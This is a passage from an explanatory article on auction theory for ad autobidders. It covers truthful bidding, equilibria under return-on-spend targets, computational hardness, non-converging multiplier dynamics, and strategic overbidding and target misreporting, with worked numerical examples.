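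Competition weakens this incentive, because a rival may push the reserve up anyway. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh design a rule of this type under which truthful bidding is approximately optimal, provided that bidders compete and that high-value and low-value items attract clearly different bids. They also describe a field experiment at Yahoo in which, as another safeguard, the researchers left the highest bid in each auction out of the data used to set reserves. A bidder is most exposed when the seller uses earlier bids to set a separate reserve for each bidder, the case that *Reserve Pricing in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Strategic Bidders* (2019) models.

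A bid can also affect later auctions by changing what the platform learns about an ad. Rashid, Rafieian and Ghili (2026), in *Auctions Meet Bandits*, studied a large Asian app store that ranks ads by bid times a quality score, which is the store's estimate of the chance that a user installs the app. The winner pays only for installs, at the lowest bid that would still have won. They prove that truthful bidding is weakly dominant if bidders ignore the future and the platform fixes the score before it uses the bid.

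A bidder that looks ahead may do better by not bidding truthfully. A good new app might overbid to win more impressions and prove its quality sooner. An established app might deliberately lose to a newcomer with an inflated score, so that the score falls and lowers later prices.

The incentive to do the second was real, because the store gave every newcomer an initial average score of 0.1, while the median newcomer's true install rate was 0.0013. The auction therefore initially counted a typical newcomer's bid at about 77 times its proper weight. Established apps were in much the same position as if their rivals were overbidding, except that the platform caused the inflation.

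Advertisers don't seem to have acted on this opportunity. Rashid and colleagues estimate that advertisers gave no weight to the future in 93.6% of pairs of established app and keyword, and they find no sign that good newcomers started with high bids and then cut them. What advertisers did may not have been the most profitable strategy, though. They also managed their budgets by hand, and an autobidder could exploit such opportunities more systematically. Still, the possible gain looks limited, because a strong new competitor arrived about once every 70 auctions, so pushing down one rival's score helped only briefly.

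### Why the dominance is only weak

Truthful bidding is never worse than another bid, but within a single auction it often ties with many others. Suppose a rival values a slot at $1 and bids $3, while the shop values it at $2. Any shop bid below $3 loses the auction and gains nothing. Truthful bidding has an advantage over these other bids only because the shop doesn't know the rival's bid in advance. If the rival bid $1.20, a shop bidding $0.50 would miss a gain of $0.80. If the rival bid $2.50, a shop bidding $2.90 would win the slot at a $0.50 loss.

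Weak dominance doesn't rule out strange equilibria. Banchio and colleagues mention one in which a low-value bidder always bids infinity and everyone else bids zero. No bidder gains by changing its bid, since the others can't win profitably and the aggressive bidder pays nothing. An autobidder with more slack than it can spend has no upper limit on its multiplier, so it could bid this aggressively even if nobody intended it to intimidate rivals.

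A losing bid doesn't affect the shop in that auction, but if the shop is the runner-up, its bid sets what the winner pays. If the shop bid $0.50 instead of $2, the rival that bids $3 would have $1.50 more slack. Li and Tang therefore warn that truthful bidding is secure only when the other bidders don't respond to each other's bids, and autobidders do respond.

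## What bids the autobidders settle on

An autobidder's best multiplier depends on the prices it faces, which in a second-price auction are other bidders' bids. When those bidders are also autobidders, a change in one's multiplier can change the best multiplier for the others. A truthful bidder therefore needs to know whether there are multipliers at which no autobidder would adjust further in order to predict the bids it will face.

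Li and Tang call such a resting point an autobidding equilibrium. It consists of a multiplier for each autobidder, between 1 and some high cap, and a division of every item among the bidders, with shares allowed. Five conditions must hold:

1. Only the highest bidders on an item get any of it.
2. A winner pays the highest bid among the other bidders, in proportion to its share.
3. Every item sells in full.
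4. No autobidder pays more in total than its items are worth to it.
5. An autobidder that pays less in total than its items are worth has its multiplier at the cap.

Conditions 1 to 3 are the rules of the auction, and condition 4 is the RoS constraint. Condition 5, which Li and Tang call maximal pacing, makes each autobidder buy as much as it can. For example, an autobidder with a multiplier of 1.5 already wins everything priced below 1.5 times its value. Anything more would cost at least 1.5 times what it is worth, and under condition 5 the autobidder has no slack left to pay for it. Its multiplier is therefore a best response to the others' bids. The cap is needed because an autobidder with more slack than it can spend would otherwise raise its multiplier without limit.

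### Why an ordinary equilibrium can fail

The usual concept in game theory is a pure Nash equilibrium, in which each bidder's bids are a best response to everyone else's. Li and Tang give a market with two goods in which this concept fails. Bidder 1 values each good at $1. Bidder 2 values the first at $0 and the second at $3.

Bidder 1 wins the first good for free, which gives it $1 of slack. If bidder 2 bids its value of $3 on the second good, half of that good costs bidder 1 $1.50 and is worth $0.50 to it, so buying half uses up the slack. Bidder 1 therefore uses a multiplier of 3 and ties with bidder 2. Bidder 2 pays $1.50 for its half, which is worth $1.50 to it. In the only autobidding equilibrium of this market, bidder 1 has a multiplier of 3, bidder 2 has a multiplier of 1, and they split the second good equally.

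These bids are not a pure Nash equilibrium, because bidder 2 could bid $3.01 and win the whole good for $3, still meeting its target. But bidder 1 would have its $1 of slack again, so it would match the higher bid and take a slightly smaller share. Bidder 2 would then be paying $3.01 per unit for something worth $3 and would have to lower its bid.

Li and Tang write that no rule for breaking ties restores a pure Nash equilibrium here, but this is only true if a tied bidder can choose its share. Suppose a coin flip settles every tie and bidder 2 uses a multiplier of 2, bidding $6. Half of the second good would then cost bidder 1 $2.50 more than that half is worth, which exceeds its slack, so neither bidder could do better by changing its bid. But a real autobidder enters thousands of similar auctions and can win whatever share it likes by moving its bid up and down around the tie, so Li and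 Tang's definition describes an ad market better.

### A market with three equilibria

There can be more than one equilibrium. Suppose bidder 1 values two goods at $2 and $1, and bidder 2 values them at $1 and $2. Paes Leme and colleagues list the equilibrium pairs of multipliers for this example, and the resulting bids determine welfare and revenue.

| | Multipliers (bidder 1, bidder 2) | Winners | Prices | Welfare | Revenue |
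|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful bids | 1, 1 | Each wins its favourite | $1, $1 | $4 | $2 |
| Balanced equilibrium | 2, 2 | Each wins its favourite | $2, $2 | $4 | $4 |
| Bidder 1 dominates | 2 or more, 1 | Bidder 1 wins both | $1, $2 | $3 | $3 |
| Bidder 2 dominates | 1, 2 or more | Bidder 2 wins both | $2, $1 | $3 | $3 |

Truthful bids are not an equilibrium for value maximisers, since each would have $1 of slack. In the balanced equilibrium the goods go to the same bidders as under truthful bidding, and overbidding only moves $2 from the bidders to the seller. In the other two, a quarter of the welfare disappears as well. (The loss can be larger in other markets, up to half, as the section on welfare explains.)

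In a one-sided equilibrium, the losing bidder cannot win a good without missing its return-on-spend target. If bidder 1 uses a multiplier of 3, it bids $6 and $3, so bidder 2 would have to pay more than either good is worth to it. Bidder 2 wins no good at a price below its value that could offset this loss. Bidder 1's high multiplier does not raise what it pays, because bidder 2's low bids set the prices.

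The autobidders' equilibrium also affects what an outside bidder pays. Suppose there is another slot that the shoe shop values at $2 and both autobidders value at $0.50. The shop wins it in every case by bidding truthfully. It would pay $0.50 if the autobidders were truthful and $1 in the balanced equilibrium. In a one-sided equilibrium it pays between $1 and $2, because the dominant autobidder's multiplier can be anywhere from 2 to 4. Above 4, that autobidder would win the slot itself and miss its target. Across these cases, the shop's gain ranges from $1.50 to nothing.

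Soft budgets can also produce multiple equilibria. *Non-quasi-linear Agents in Quasi-linear Mechanisms* (2020) uses the same values for two buyers with soft budgets, who are hurt ten times as much by each dollar they spend beyond the first $0.50. This market again has one symmetric and two asymmetric equilibria, but they differ much less in the buyers' total willingness to pay for what they win, which is $1.30 in the symmetric equilibrium and $1.275 in the others.

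### Why equilibria are hard to compute

Li and Tang prove that every market of this kind has an autobidding equilibrium. Their proof replaces the auction with a smoothed version, in which all bidders close to the top bid share the good and a steep penalty replaces the ban on overspending by autobidders. A classical theorem guarantees a pure Nash equilibrium in the smoothed game. As the smoothing shrinks to zero, these equilibria approach a point that meets the five conditions.

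The proof gives no practical way to find that point, and there may not be one. Li and Tang prove that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard, even if the answer may be off by a small constant percentage. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a fast method. In a typical one, you are given the start of a path in an enormous network and have to find the end of some path. An end must exist, but following the path to it may take too long to be practical.

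The proof works by building logic gates out of bidders. Here is one gate, with Li and Tang's numbers scaled up to whole dollars.

| Good | Worth to the gate bidder | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Three input goods | $28 each | $12 to $24 each |
| Fourth good | $42 | $84 (reserve) |
| Fifth good | $21 | $84 (reserve) |

Each input good has an input bidder that values the good at $6 and, with a multiplier between 2 and 4, bids between $12 and $24. The gate bidder always outbids the input bidder and pays the input bidder's bid.

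If all three input multipliers are 2, the gate bidder pays $36 for goods worth $84 and has $48 of slack. It spends $42 of that on the fourth good and the remaining $6 on a small share of the fifth. The fifth good is worth $21 to it, and it must bid $84 to get any of it, so its multiplier is 4. If at least one input multiplier is 4, the slack is at most $36. The gate bidder can then afford only part of the fourth good, so its multiplier is exactly 2.

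The gate bidder's multiplier is therefore high when all the inputs are low, and low when any input is high. This is a NOR gate, and copies of it can be combined to build any logic circuit. The bidder's multiplier can set the price of an input good for another gate, and gates can be linked this way in a loop. Finding an equilibrium then means finding mutually consistent settings for all the gates.

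This is possible because the runner-up sets the winner's price, so the input bidders control the gate bidder's slack even though they never win anything from it.

Finding an exact equilibrium is even harder. Huang, Liu and Yan (2026), in *On the Complexity of Exact Autobidding Equilibria*, prove that the problem is FIXP-complete, which makes it as hard as finding an exact Nash equilibrium among three players. In some markets, every equilibrium has irrational multipliers, which cannot be written as fractions. The FIXP-completeness result holds even if at most two bidders want each good and each bidder wants at most four goods. *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) proves the same for Li and Tang's model. The difficulty comes entirely from overbidding, because if multipliers are capped at 1, everyone bids truthfully and the equilibrium is trivial to find.

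The seller's revenue depends on which equilibrium the autobidders reach. In the market with two goods, the balanced equilibrium brings in $4 and a one-sided one $3. With two added slots like the shoe shop's, the balanced equilibrium brings in $6 in total, while a one-sided one can bring in $7, because the dominant autobidder pushes up the prices of slots it never wins. Li and Tang use many such pairs of bidders as on-off switches to prove that finding the equilibrium with the highest revenue or welfare is APX-hard. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a result within some fixed percentage of the best.

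*Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) proves that it is NP-hard to find an equilibrium whose welfare is guaranteed to be within any fixed factor below 2 of the best equilibrium's. The threshold cannot be higher than 2, because every autobidding equilibrium achieves at least half of the best possible welfare. It is also NP-hard to decide whether a market has an equilibrium that achieves noticeably more than half of the best possible welfare. For revenue, no constant factor is achievable, again assuming P ≠ NP.

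In the markets used in these proofs, finding some equilibrium is easy, and the only hard part is finding a good one. Even a platform that knew every value would therefore have no general method for steering its autobidders to a good outcome. Partial knowledge of the values helps if the platform uses it to set reserve prices. With estimates of accuracy $\gamma$, where 1 is perfect, Anagnostides and colleagues put the hard threshold at $2/(1+\gamma)$, or about 1.11 for $\gamma = 0.8$.

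These are all worst-case results about markets that the researchers built to be difficult. Li and Tang also ran a simple iterative method on bidding data from a large ad platform. In their pre-tests, it reached essentially the same equilibrium on each dataset, whatever settings they used. This is somewhat reassuring, but the data covered only bidders that had passed the platform's earlier filtering rounds, which Li and Tang warn may make the problem simpler. They also don't take the agreement across settings as evidence that the equilibrium was unique.

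### Markets that never settle

Autobidders adjust their multipliers over time rather than computing an equilibrium directly. Under Paes Leme and colleagues' adjustment rule, each autobidder changes its multiplier at a rate equal to its slack. They study where the multipliers go when every autobidder follows this rule at once.

In the market with values of $2 and $1, each bidder pays the other's multiplier for its favourite good, as long as each wins its favourite. The rule is then

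$$\frac{dm_1}{dt} = 2 - m_2, \qquad \frac{dm_2}{dt} = 2 - m_1.$$

Both rates are zero at the balanced equilibrium, but subtracting one equation from the other shows that the gap $m_1 - m_2$ grows at a rate equal to itself, so any small gap grows exponentially. If bidder 1's multiplier drifts up to 2.1, bidder 2 pays $2.10 for a good worth $2 and lowers its multiplier. This makes bidder 1's good cheaper, and bidder 1 uses the new slack to raise its multiplier further. The process ends with one multiplier at 2 and the other at 1. Autobidders following this rule therefore will not stay at the balanced equilibrium, the only one that gives each good to the right bidder.

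Paes Leme and colleagues prove that with two bidders and many small items, the multipliers always settle if they stay bounded. With three bidders, the multipliers can cycle instead. In their example, bidder 1 values three goods at $2, $1 and $0, bidder 2 values them at $0, $2 and $1, and bidder 3 at $1, $0 and $2. Each bidder sets the price of the next one's favourite good. If bidder 1 raises its multiplier, bidder 2 overspends and lowers its own. Bidder 3 then gains slack and raises its multiplier, which makes bidder 1 overspend and lower its own. The same sequence then repeats with raises and cuts swapped.

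An equilibrium exists here too, with all three multipliers at 2, but a small disturbance grows as it travels around the ring. Paes Leme and colleagues simulated the market with values spread narrowly around these numbers, and the multipliers reached the same repeating cycle from different random starting points. In a ring of four bidders, the multipliers settled, with high and low values alternating around the ring. In a ring of five they cycled, because an odd number of bidders cannot alternate all the way around.

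*Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* shows that the multipliers need not even repeat. It proves that autobidders following the same rule can imitate a broad class of physical systems as closely as one likes, including Chua's circuit, an electronic circuit known for chaotic behaviour. In the simulated market that imitates this circuit, a small difference in starting multipliers grows at an estimated rate of about 0.142 per unit of the model's time, doubling roughly every five units. Forecasting such a market far ahead would require knowing its current state with impossible precision.

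A single autobidder can behave chaotically as well, if the seller sets reserve prices. Take the simple market from earlier, where every item is worth $1 and prices are spread evenly from zero, except that the prices are now reserves. In suitable units the slack at multiplier $m$ is $m - m^2/2$, which is zero at the best multiplier of 2. Suppose the autobidder updates in separate steps of size $\eta$:

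$$m_{t+1} = m_t + \eta\left(m_t - \frac{m_t^2}{2}\right).$$

After rescaling, this is the logistic map, a standard textbook example of chaos. If $\eta$ is below 2, the multiplier settles at 2. Once $\eta$ passes 2, the multiplier starts to cycle, and near $\eta = 3$ it becomes chaotic. At $\eta = 3$, a multiplier that starts at 1 is 1.71 after eight updates, while one that starts at 1.01 is 0.01.

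This example is fragile because it needs very large steps and a multiplier that falls below 1, which a sensible autobidder never allows. With a floor of 1, the two autobidders just described both end up alternating between 1 and 2.5. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* reports a similar result for the market with two bidders, where chaos also appears at large step sizes and a floor of 1 turns it into a cycle of length two. The imitation of Chua's circuit has neither weakness, since it changes the multipliers continuously and keeps them above 1. But it relies on a carefully arranged set of values and reserves that is unlikely to occur exactly in practice.

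Cycles can occur without return targets. Yang and colleagues simulated utility maximisers with budgets that used two common bidding algorithms, and the multipliers cycled under both. Cycling affects the regret guarantees that a single autobidder has in a stable market, because their regret analysis includes a term for how much the bidding varies, and that term grows in proportion to time in a recurring cycle.

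The most encouraging result also concerns budgets. *Convergence of Pacing Dynamics in Second-Price Auction Markets* finds that there is only one equilibrium, and that the usual adjustment rules reach it, if each bidder's spending responds more to its own multiplier than to all its rivals' multipliers combined. In the special case where bidders' values vary between impressions according to a logit model, having enough rivals with comparable bids on every type of item is sufficient. Multiple equilibria or bids that never settle are more likely where one advertiser wins by a wide margin and pays a price set by much weaker rivals, as the gate bidder does and, less extremely, the bidders in the rings do. It seems reasonable to expect bids to settle more reliably in crowded auctions with return targets too, although the theorem doesn't cover them.

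### Best responses when bids keep moving

If the shoe shop's bid has no effect on its rivals, bidding its value is still best in each auction, whether the rivals' multipliers settle, cycle or move chaotically. If they don't settle, the shop only loses the ability to predict its profit.

The autobidders are in a weaker position because, in an equilibrium, each one's multiplier is best only given the others' current bids. Li and Tang therefore think these auctions are less safe than they appear. A change by one bidder can set off a chain of adjustments that ends in a different equilibrium, and all that matters to that bidder then is how its results after the change compare with those before. Outside equilibrium, an autobidder is always responding to prices that are about to change.

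The shop faces the same problem when its bids do affect its rivals. Suppose the market with values of $2 and $1 is at its balanced equilibrium, and the shop starts bidding $2.10 on the first good. It loses to bidder 1's bid of $4, but bidder 1 now pays $2.10 for a good worth $2, so it lowers its multiplier. That makes bidder 2's favourite good cheaper, so bidder 2 raises its multiplier. Even if the shop then stops bidding, bidder 2 still ends up winning both goods.

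## When rivals' bids react, a truthful bidder can do better

The shoe shop bid $2.10 on a good it could not win and accidentally moved two autobidders to a different equilibrium, gaining nothing itself. A bidder that knows how its rivals adjust can cause such a shift deliberately. Li and Tang note in a footnote that even a utility maximiser with no constraints can gain by misbidding if one of its opponents has a constraint.

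The proof that truthful bidding is best assumes that rivals' bids are fixed, so it doesn't apply here. An overbid that loses costs the bidder nothing, but it can use up slack in an autobidder's RoS constraint that would otherwise have let it outbid others elsewhere.

### An example with three items

In this invented example, R is an autobidder with a return-on-spend target, U is a utility maximiser with no constraints, and an outsider always bids its value of $6 on item C.

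| | Item A | Item B | Item C |
|---|---|---|---|
| R's value | $10 | $6 | $5 |
| U's value | $4 | $8 | $0 |
| Outsider's bid | none | none | $6 |

The outcome depends on whether R overbids and on what U bids for A, an item that U does not expect to win.

| | Everyone truthful | R autobids, U truthful | R autobids, U bids $9.50 on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| R's multiplier | 1 | Above 1.33 | 1.2 |
| Item A | R pays $4 | R pays $4 | R pays $9.50 |
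| Item B | U pays $6 | R pays $8 | U pays $7.20 |
| Item C | Outsider pays $5 | R pays $6 | R and outsider pay $3 each for half |
| U's surplus | $2 | $0 | $0.80 |
| Revenue | $15 | $18 | $22.70 |
| Total value to winners | $24 | $21 | $23.50 |

When R autobids and U is truthful, R buys A for $4 and gets $6 of slack. Winning B at $8 uses $2 of it, and winning C at $6 uses another $1. R wins all three and has $3 of slack left. U can't do better by changing its bid on B, because it would have to pay more than $8 to win.

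Now U raises its bid on A to $9.50 and changes nothing else. R's three purchases now cost $23.50 and are worth $21, so R lowers its multiplier. Below 1.33 it loses B. A and C still cost $15.50 and are worth $15, so R keeps lowering the multiplier until it ties with the outsider on C at 1.2. R then wins half of C (as before, half an item stands for half of many similar slots), which costs $0.50 more than it is worth and uses up the $0.50 of slack from A. At this multiplier, R bids $7.20 on B, and U wins B with its truthful bid of $8.

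U gains $0.80 by bidding on an item that it doesn't win and doesn't want at that price. The seller gains $4.70, while the value that R wins drops from $21 to $12.50. Total value rises because B goes back to the bidder that values it most, but U would have made the same bid even if it had lowered total value.

U still does worse than it would if R were truthful. More generally, if every rival bids at least its own value, U can never earn more than it would by bidding truthfully against rivals that bid exactly their values, because higher rival bids can only raise U's prices or make it lose. RoS autobidders without a binding budget have multipliers of at least 1, so by manipulating them U can at most undo the harm their overbidding does to it. In the example, that limit is $2.

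### What an extra dollar on the rival's bill does

Suppose U raises the price of an item that R still wins by a small amount $\delta$. R loses $\delta$ of slack and has to recover it by giving up some of its other purchases. It first gives up the ones that are most expensive relative to their value, which cost $m$ times their value, where $m$ is R's multiplier. Giving up one dollar of value at that price saves $m$ dollars of spending and so recovers $m - 1$ dollars of slack. The value that R gives up is therefore

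$$\Delta = \frac{\delta}{m-1}.$$

Since $m = 1 + 1/\lambda$, this equals $\lambda\delta$, which matches the earlier interpretation of $\lambda$ as the value of another dollar of slack. Each extra dollar on R's bill makes R give up $5 of value at a multiplier of 1.2 and $1 at a multiplier of 2. In the example, if U raises its bid on A from $9.50 to $9.60, R gives up $0.50 of value, which is a tenth of C.

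U gains nothing from that last ten cents, however, because R's multiplier stays at 1.2 and so does its bid on B. U only profits if the multiplier falls, and how far it falls depends on how many items are near R's cut-off. Let $h$ be the density of those items, meaning that lowering the multiplier by a small amount $\epsilon$ makes R lose items worth $h\epsilon$ to it. Then the multiplier falls by $\delta / ((m-1)h)$. If the items that U wins with R as the runner-up are worth $W$ to R, U's saving is approximately

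$$\frac{W\,\delta}{(m-1)\,h}.$$

In the simple market from earlier, every item is worth $1 to R and prices are spread evenly. Suppose there are 1,000 items for each dollar of the price range, and U wins 100 other slots, each also worth $1 to R, on which R is the runner-up. If prices start at zero, R's multiplier is 2, and adding $1 to R's bill lowers the multiplier by about 0.001, which saves U about $0.10. If prices start at $0.90, R's multiplier is 1.1, and adding $1 to R's bill lowers the multiplier by about 0.01, which saves U about $1.

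So a rival that overbids only slightly is the easiest to push, but U also gains the least from pushing it. Even if U could force the multiplier down to 1, U would save only $10 on its 100 slots when the multiplier starts at 1.1, compared with $100 when it starts at 2.

### When the gain disappears

A rival with enough slack doesn't react. In the three-item market, R has $3 left over when U is truthful, so U can raise its bid on A from $4 to $7 without changing who wins any item. Between $7 and $9, R gradually gives up B, but its multiplier stays at 1.33, and U pays for its share of B at its full value of $8 for the whole item. U's surplus becomes positive only once its bid on A passes $9.

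U also has to be the bidder that sets R's price. If somebody else already bids $9.50 on A, a lower bid from U makes no difference. But U doesn't need to overbid, because R already has only $0.50 of slack and U gets B for $7.20 by bidding truthfully. In an auction with many close competitors, their bids limit R's slack without U having to overbid.

Competition for the items U wants also reduces the gain. If a third bidder offers $7.90 for B, U's price can't fall below $7.90 however low R's bid goes, so U gains $0.10 instead of $0.80. R's other competitors also benefit from its lower multiplier, but only U takes the risk of bidding too high on A.

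Under Feng and colleagues' learning rule, taking $50 of slack from an autobidder with a multiplier of 2 lowers the multiplier to about 1.61 if the campaign has 10,000 auctions, but only to about 1.95 if it has a million. U would need to add ten times as much to the larger campaign's bill to get the same reaction, and R starts to recover its slack as soon as U stops.

Bidding to weaken the wrong rival can backfire. The shop's $2.10 bid weakened one of the two autobidders and left the other dominant. If the shop also wants the slot that both autobidders value at $0.50, which it used to get for $1, the dominant one may now raise the price to as much as $2.

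Evidence on how often such gains exist in realistic markets is mostly reassuring. *Multiplicative Pacing Equilibria in Auction Markets* simulates bidders with budgets and finds that they have little incentive to misreport their values or budgets when auctions have enough participants. For bidders with return targets, Li and Tang find that the gap between an advertiser's best and worst equilibrium seems to shrink as more bidders compete for each item. They also find that large, realistic markets remain sensitive to small changes in values. A bidder might therefore move such a market by overbidding, but it would have trouble predicting whether it would benefit.

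### Winning the wrong item

U's plan depends on losing A. U's bid on A has to be above $9 to bring any benefit and below $10 to be safe. R's bid can mislead U about that upper limit. At a multiplier of 1.2, R bids $12 on A, so U might think it can safely bid $10.50. But R would then pay $10.50 for an item worth $10, with no slack elsewhere to cover the difference. R would lower its multiplier below 1.05 and lose A. U would win A and pay between $10 and $10.50 for something worth $4 to it. U would also get B more cheaply, for $6 to $6.30, but would still lose between $4 and $4.80 overall. One such mistake would cancel the gains from five or six successful rounds.

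U is unlikely to know R's value exactly. Suppose it only knows that R's value for A is equally likely to be any amount from $9 to $11. If U bids $9, it never wins A, and it gains $0.80 whenever R's value is below $10, for an average gain of $0.40. If it bids $9.50, it still gains $0.80 half the time, but a quarter of the time its bid exceeds R's value and it loses at least $3, so it loses money on average. U therefore does best to bid the lowest value that R might have. U gains less from this strategy when it is less certain of R's value. If R's value could be anywhere from $8 to $12, a bid of $8 gains $0.80 only a quarter of the time, for an average gain of $0.20.

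The risk grows if several bidders try the same thing. If two utility maximisers both bid about $9.50 on A and R drops out, one of them wins A and pays the other's inflated bid. *Budget Constraints in Combinatorial Clock Auctions* describes a similar danger in a format that sells packages of items. Bidders can bid above their own budgets to raise rivals' costs, and the most aggressive bidder gets the highest surplus. If they fail to coordinate on who that will be, they have to pay more than their budgets.

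### Draining a rival's budget

Economists studied this kind of manipulation long before autobidding, mostly in auctions where rivals had budgets. *Multiple-Object Auctions with Budget Constrained Bidders* (Benoît and Krishna, 1999) gives an example in which a seller auctions two objects one after the other with open ascending bids. The objects are worth $50 and $40 to every bidder. Bidder 1 has $100, enough to buy both at full value, and bidder 2 has $80.

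If bidder 1 won the first object, both bidders could still afford $40 for the second, so neither would profit from it. Bidder 2 is therefore willing to bid up to $50 for the first. Bidder 1 bids up to just below $50 and then lets bidder 2 win. Bidder 2 has only $30 left, so bidder 1 gets the $40 object for $30. Bidder 1 never bids more than an object is worth to it, so a bidder can raise a rival's costs without overbidding.

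This has happened in practice. Benoît and Krishna cite Salant's account of the US radio spectrum auctions of the 1990s. The telephone company GTE studied its rivals' budgets beforehand, and Salant describes the advantage of bidding on less important licences so that rivals had less to spend on others. *Sequential Auctions of Identical Items with Budget-Constrained Bidders* (2012) cites empirical work by Zhou and Lukose suggesting that bidders in sequential auctions try to exhaust their competitors' budgets. In *Perfect Equilibria in Budget-Constrained Sequential Auctions* (1988), Pitchik and Schotter ran laboratory experiments and found that budgets changed how people bid and that equilibrium theory generally predicted prices well.

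*Sequential Auctions with Budget-Constrained Bidders* (Jeitschko and Severinov, 2013) studies two bidders with equal, tight budgets and two items sold in turn by second-price auction. The loser of the first auction sets the price the winner pays, and the winner then bids its remaining budget on the second item. Each extra dollar in the losing bid therefore lowers the loser's price for the second item by a dollar.

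When values are equally likely to be $8 or $10 and budgets are $12, under their formulas a high-value bidder bids $6.50 in the first auction and a low-value bidder picks a bid at random between $5.75 and $6.50. Both bid well below value because losing has become attractive too, but a low-value bidder bids almost as much as a high-value one to use up its rival's budget.

An autobidder that has to find another $\delta$ gives up more value if it has a return target than if it has a budget. When a budget binds, giving up an item frees its whole price, so a rival with multiplier $m$ loses only $\delta/m$ of value. Under an RoS constraint, giving up the item frees only the amount by which its price exceeds its value, so the loss is $\delta/(m-1)$. At a multiplier of 1.2, a rival that has to find an extra dollar loses $5 of value with a return target and about $0.83 with a budget.

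On the other hand, a budget puts no lower limit on a rival's bids. *Multiplicative Pacing Equilibria in Auction Markets* gives an extreme example. The rival values two goods at $100 each but has a budget of $0.99. A second bidder, with no budget limit, values them at $0.98 and $101. If both report truthfully, the rival wins the first good for $0.98, and the second bidder pays $100 for the other good and gains $1. If the second bidder raises its losing bid on the first good to $1, the rival can no longer afford all of that good. It has to cut its multiplier to 0.01 or less, which lowers its bid on the second good from $100 to at most $1. The second bidder then gains at least $99.

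A rival with both a return target and a binding budget can collapse like this, but one with only a return target can't, because it never has to bid below its value. If the platform handles a campaign that runs out of money by removing it from some auctions instead of lowering its bids, other bidders may also have a reason to exhaust that campaign's budget to reduce prices.

### Rivals that learn as they bid

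So far the rival has moved straight to its new best multiplier. A real autobidder gets there in steps, and an opponent might profit from the way it adjusts. Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos (2026), in *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions*, examine this for two value maximisers with budgets in a long series of second-price auctions. One raises its multiplier in proportion to how far its last payment fell short of its budget per auction, and lowers it when the payment was too high. The other knows this rule and plans its bids accordingly.

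In the main example, each bidder's value for each item is a random number between 0 and 1, and each has a budget of 1 per auction. If both use the best single multiplier, which is 6, each wins 0.33 of value per auction. The strategic bidder can get 0.36 by bidding more on items it hardly wants and somewhat less on the ones it wants most. It bids enough to win a third of the time even on an item worth nothing to it. Those bids are meant to keep the rival's payments high, and they push the rival's multiplier down to about 4.8 and its value per auction down to about 0.29.

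A gain of 8% is modest, and the main theorem implies that the strategic bidder can do hardly any better. However it varies its bids, its total over $T$ auctions is at most order $T^{2/3}$ more than it could get from a rival that always responded optimally. This excess is negligible per auction in a long campaign. The theorem assumes that each of the rival's values is either zero or not tiny compared with the strategic bidder's.

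The learning rule matters because, in games without budgets, a strategic player can profit from some other learners by never letting them settle. The theorem covers budgets but not return targets, so it does not rule out a larger gain against the autobidders in this market. But the result probably carries over in part, so that a strategic player can gain little from an autobidder that corrects itself quickly, beyond the steady effect of a higher bill.

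Fikioris, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Temporal Guarantees in Budgeted Sequential Auctions*, find a stronger safeguard in a simpler setting, where every item is worth the same and bidders with budgets try to win as often as possible. A bidder that holds 30% of the money and uses a similar rule wins at least 2,700 of 10,000 auctions, even if all the others collude against it. The colluders' best strategy is to match its bid every time, so that they either win at the lowest possible price or lose and make it pay as much as possible. U bids close to R's value on A for the same reason. But the guarantee depends on the colluders having budgets, and U has no budget.

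Even when a rival has no constraint, a bidder can sometimes gain by misreporting its value, because the rival's bids react. *Auctions Between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021) simulates second-price auctions in which learning programs bid for their users. One user values the item at 0.4 and the other at 0.5. If the first user tells its program the truth, it always loses. If it claims a value of 1 instead, it always wins. The other program then loses with every bid up to 0.5, so bids near 0.5 do no better than lower ones, and its bids spread out between 0 and 0.5. The average price falls below 0.4, so the first user makes a profit. This tactic doesn't work against an autobidder whose multiplier stays at 1 or above, because that autobidder keeps bidding at least its value on items it loses.

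## Whether to give one's own autobidder the true target

Suppose an advertiser using an autobidder is a value maximiser, meaning it wants as many sales as possible at an average cost no higher than its true target. Entering a higher target risks paying too much. Entering a lower one can win more sales, because rivals' autobidders respond to the change. If rivals' bids were fixed, a lower target could never win more, since it would only restrict the advertiser's own autobidder.

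Alimohammadi and colleagues examine this possibility in their two-stage game. An advertiser's payoff is the value it wins, or minus infinity if the outcome breaks its true constraint. An auction is AIC if, in every equilibrium of the game, reporting the true constraint does at least as well as any other report. They prove that the second-price auction is not AIC, whether advertisers have return targets or budgets.

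### A lower target that wins more

Their example for return targets has two advertisers and three items. Here the items are lots of ad slots, with the targets converted to dollars. Because the target itself now varies, it is easier to measure value in expected sales than in rescaled dollars.

| | Lot 1 | Lot 2 | Lot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop's expected sales | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Rival's expected sales | 10 | 13 | 100 |

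The shop's true tCPA is $60 and the rival's is $70.

| | Shop reports $60 | Shop reports $40 |
|---|---|---|
| Shop's bid per expected sale | $100 | $160 |
| Rival's bid per expected sale | $238 | $120 |
| Lots the shop wins | 1 | 1 and 2 |
| Shop's sales | 40 | 70 |
| Shop's total payment | $2,380 | $2,760 |
| Shop's cost per sale | $59.50 | $39.43 |

Both columns are equilibria. By claiming it can't pay more than $40 per sale, the shop gets 30 more sales and a lower average cost.

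The outcome with 40 sales can't occur if the shop reports the false target. With a $40 target, the shop can pay at most $1,600 for lot 1, so the rival can't be bidding more than $160 per sale. The rival then bids at most $2,080 for lot 2, and the shop loses that lot only if it bids less than about $69 per sale. But if the shop bids that little, the rival could buy all three lots for about $6,240, far below its limit of $8,610, so it wouldn't leave lot 1 to the shop.

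The false report doesn't guarantee 70 sales. Alimohammadi and colleagues call that equilibrium unique, but their proof assumes that the shop bids at least $100 per sale, two and a half times the target it reported. If the shop bids $50 and the rival $300, the rival wins everything and neither can do better. So the shop gets 0 or 70 sales with the false target, and 0, 40 or 70 with the true one.

The budget example works the same way. One advertiser values four items at $2.10, $40, $30 and $20 and has a budget of $20. The other values them at $1, $20, $25 and $100 and has a budget of $49. If both report truthfully, there is an equilibrium in which the first advertiser wins two items, worth $42.10, for $19.11. If it reports a budget of $10, it wins three, worth $72.10, for $10. The rival now bids only about 22% of its values, and those bids set the first advertiser's prices. Again, the first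 advertiser could also win the same three items under its true report, but at a higher price.

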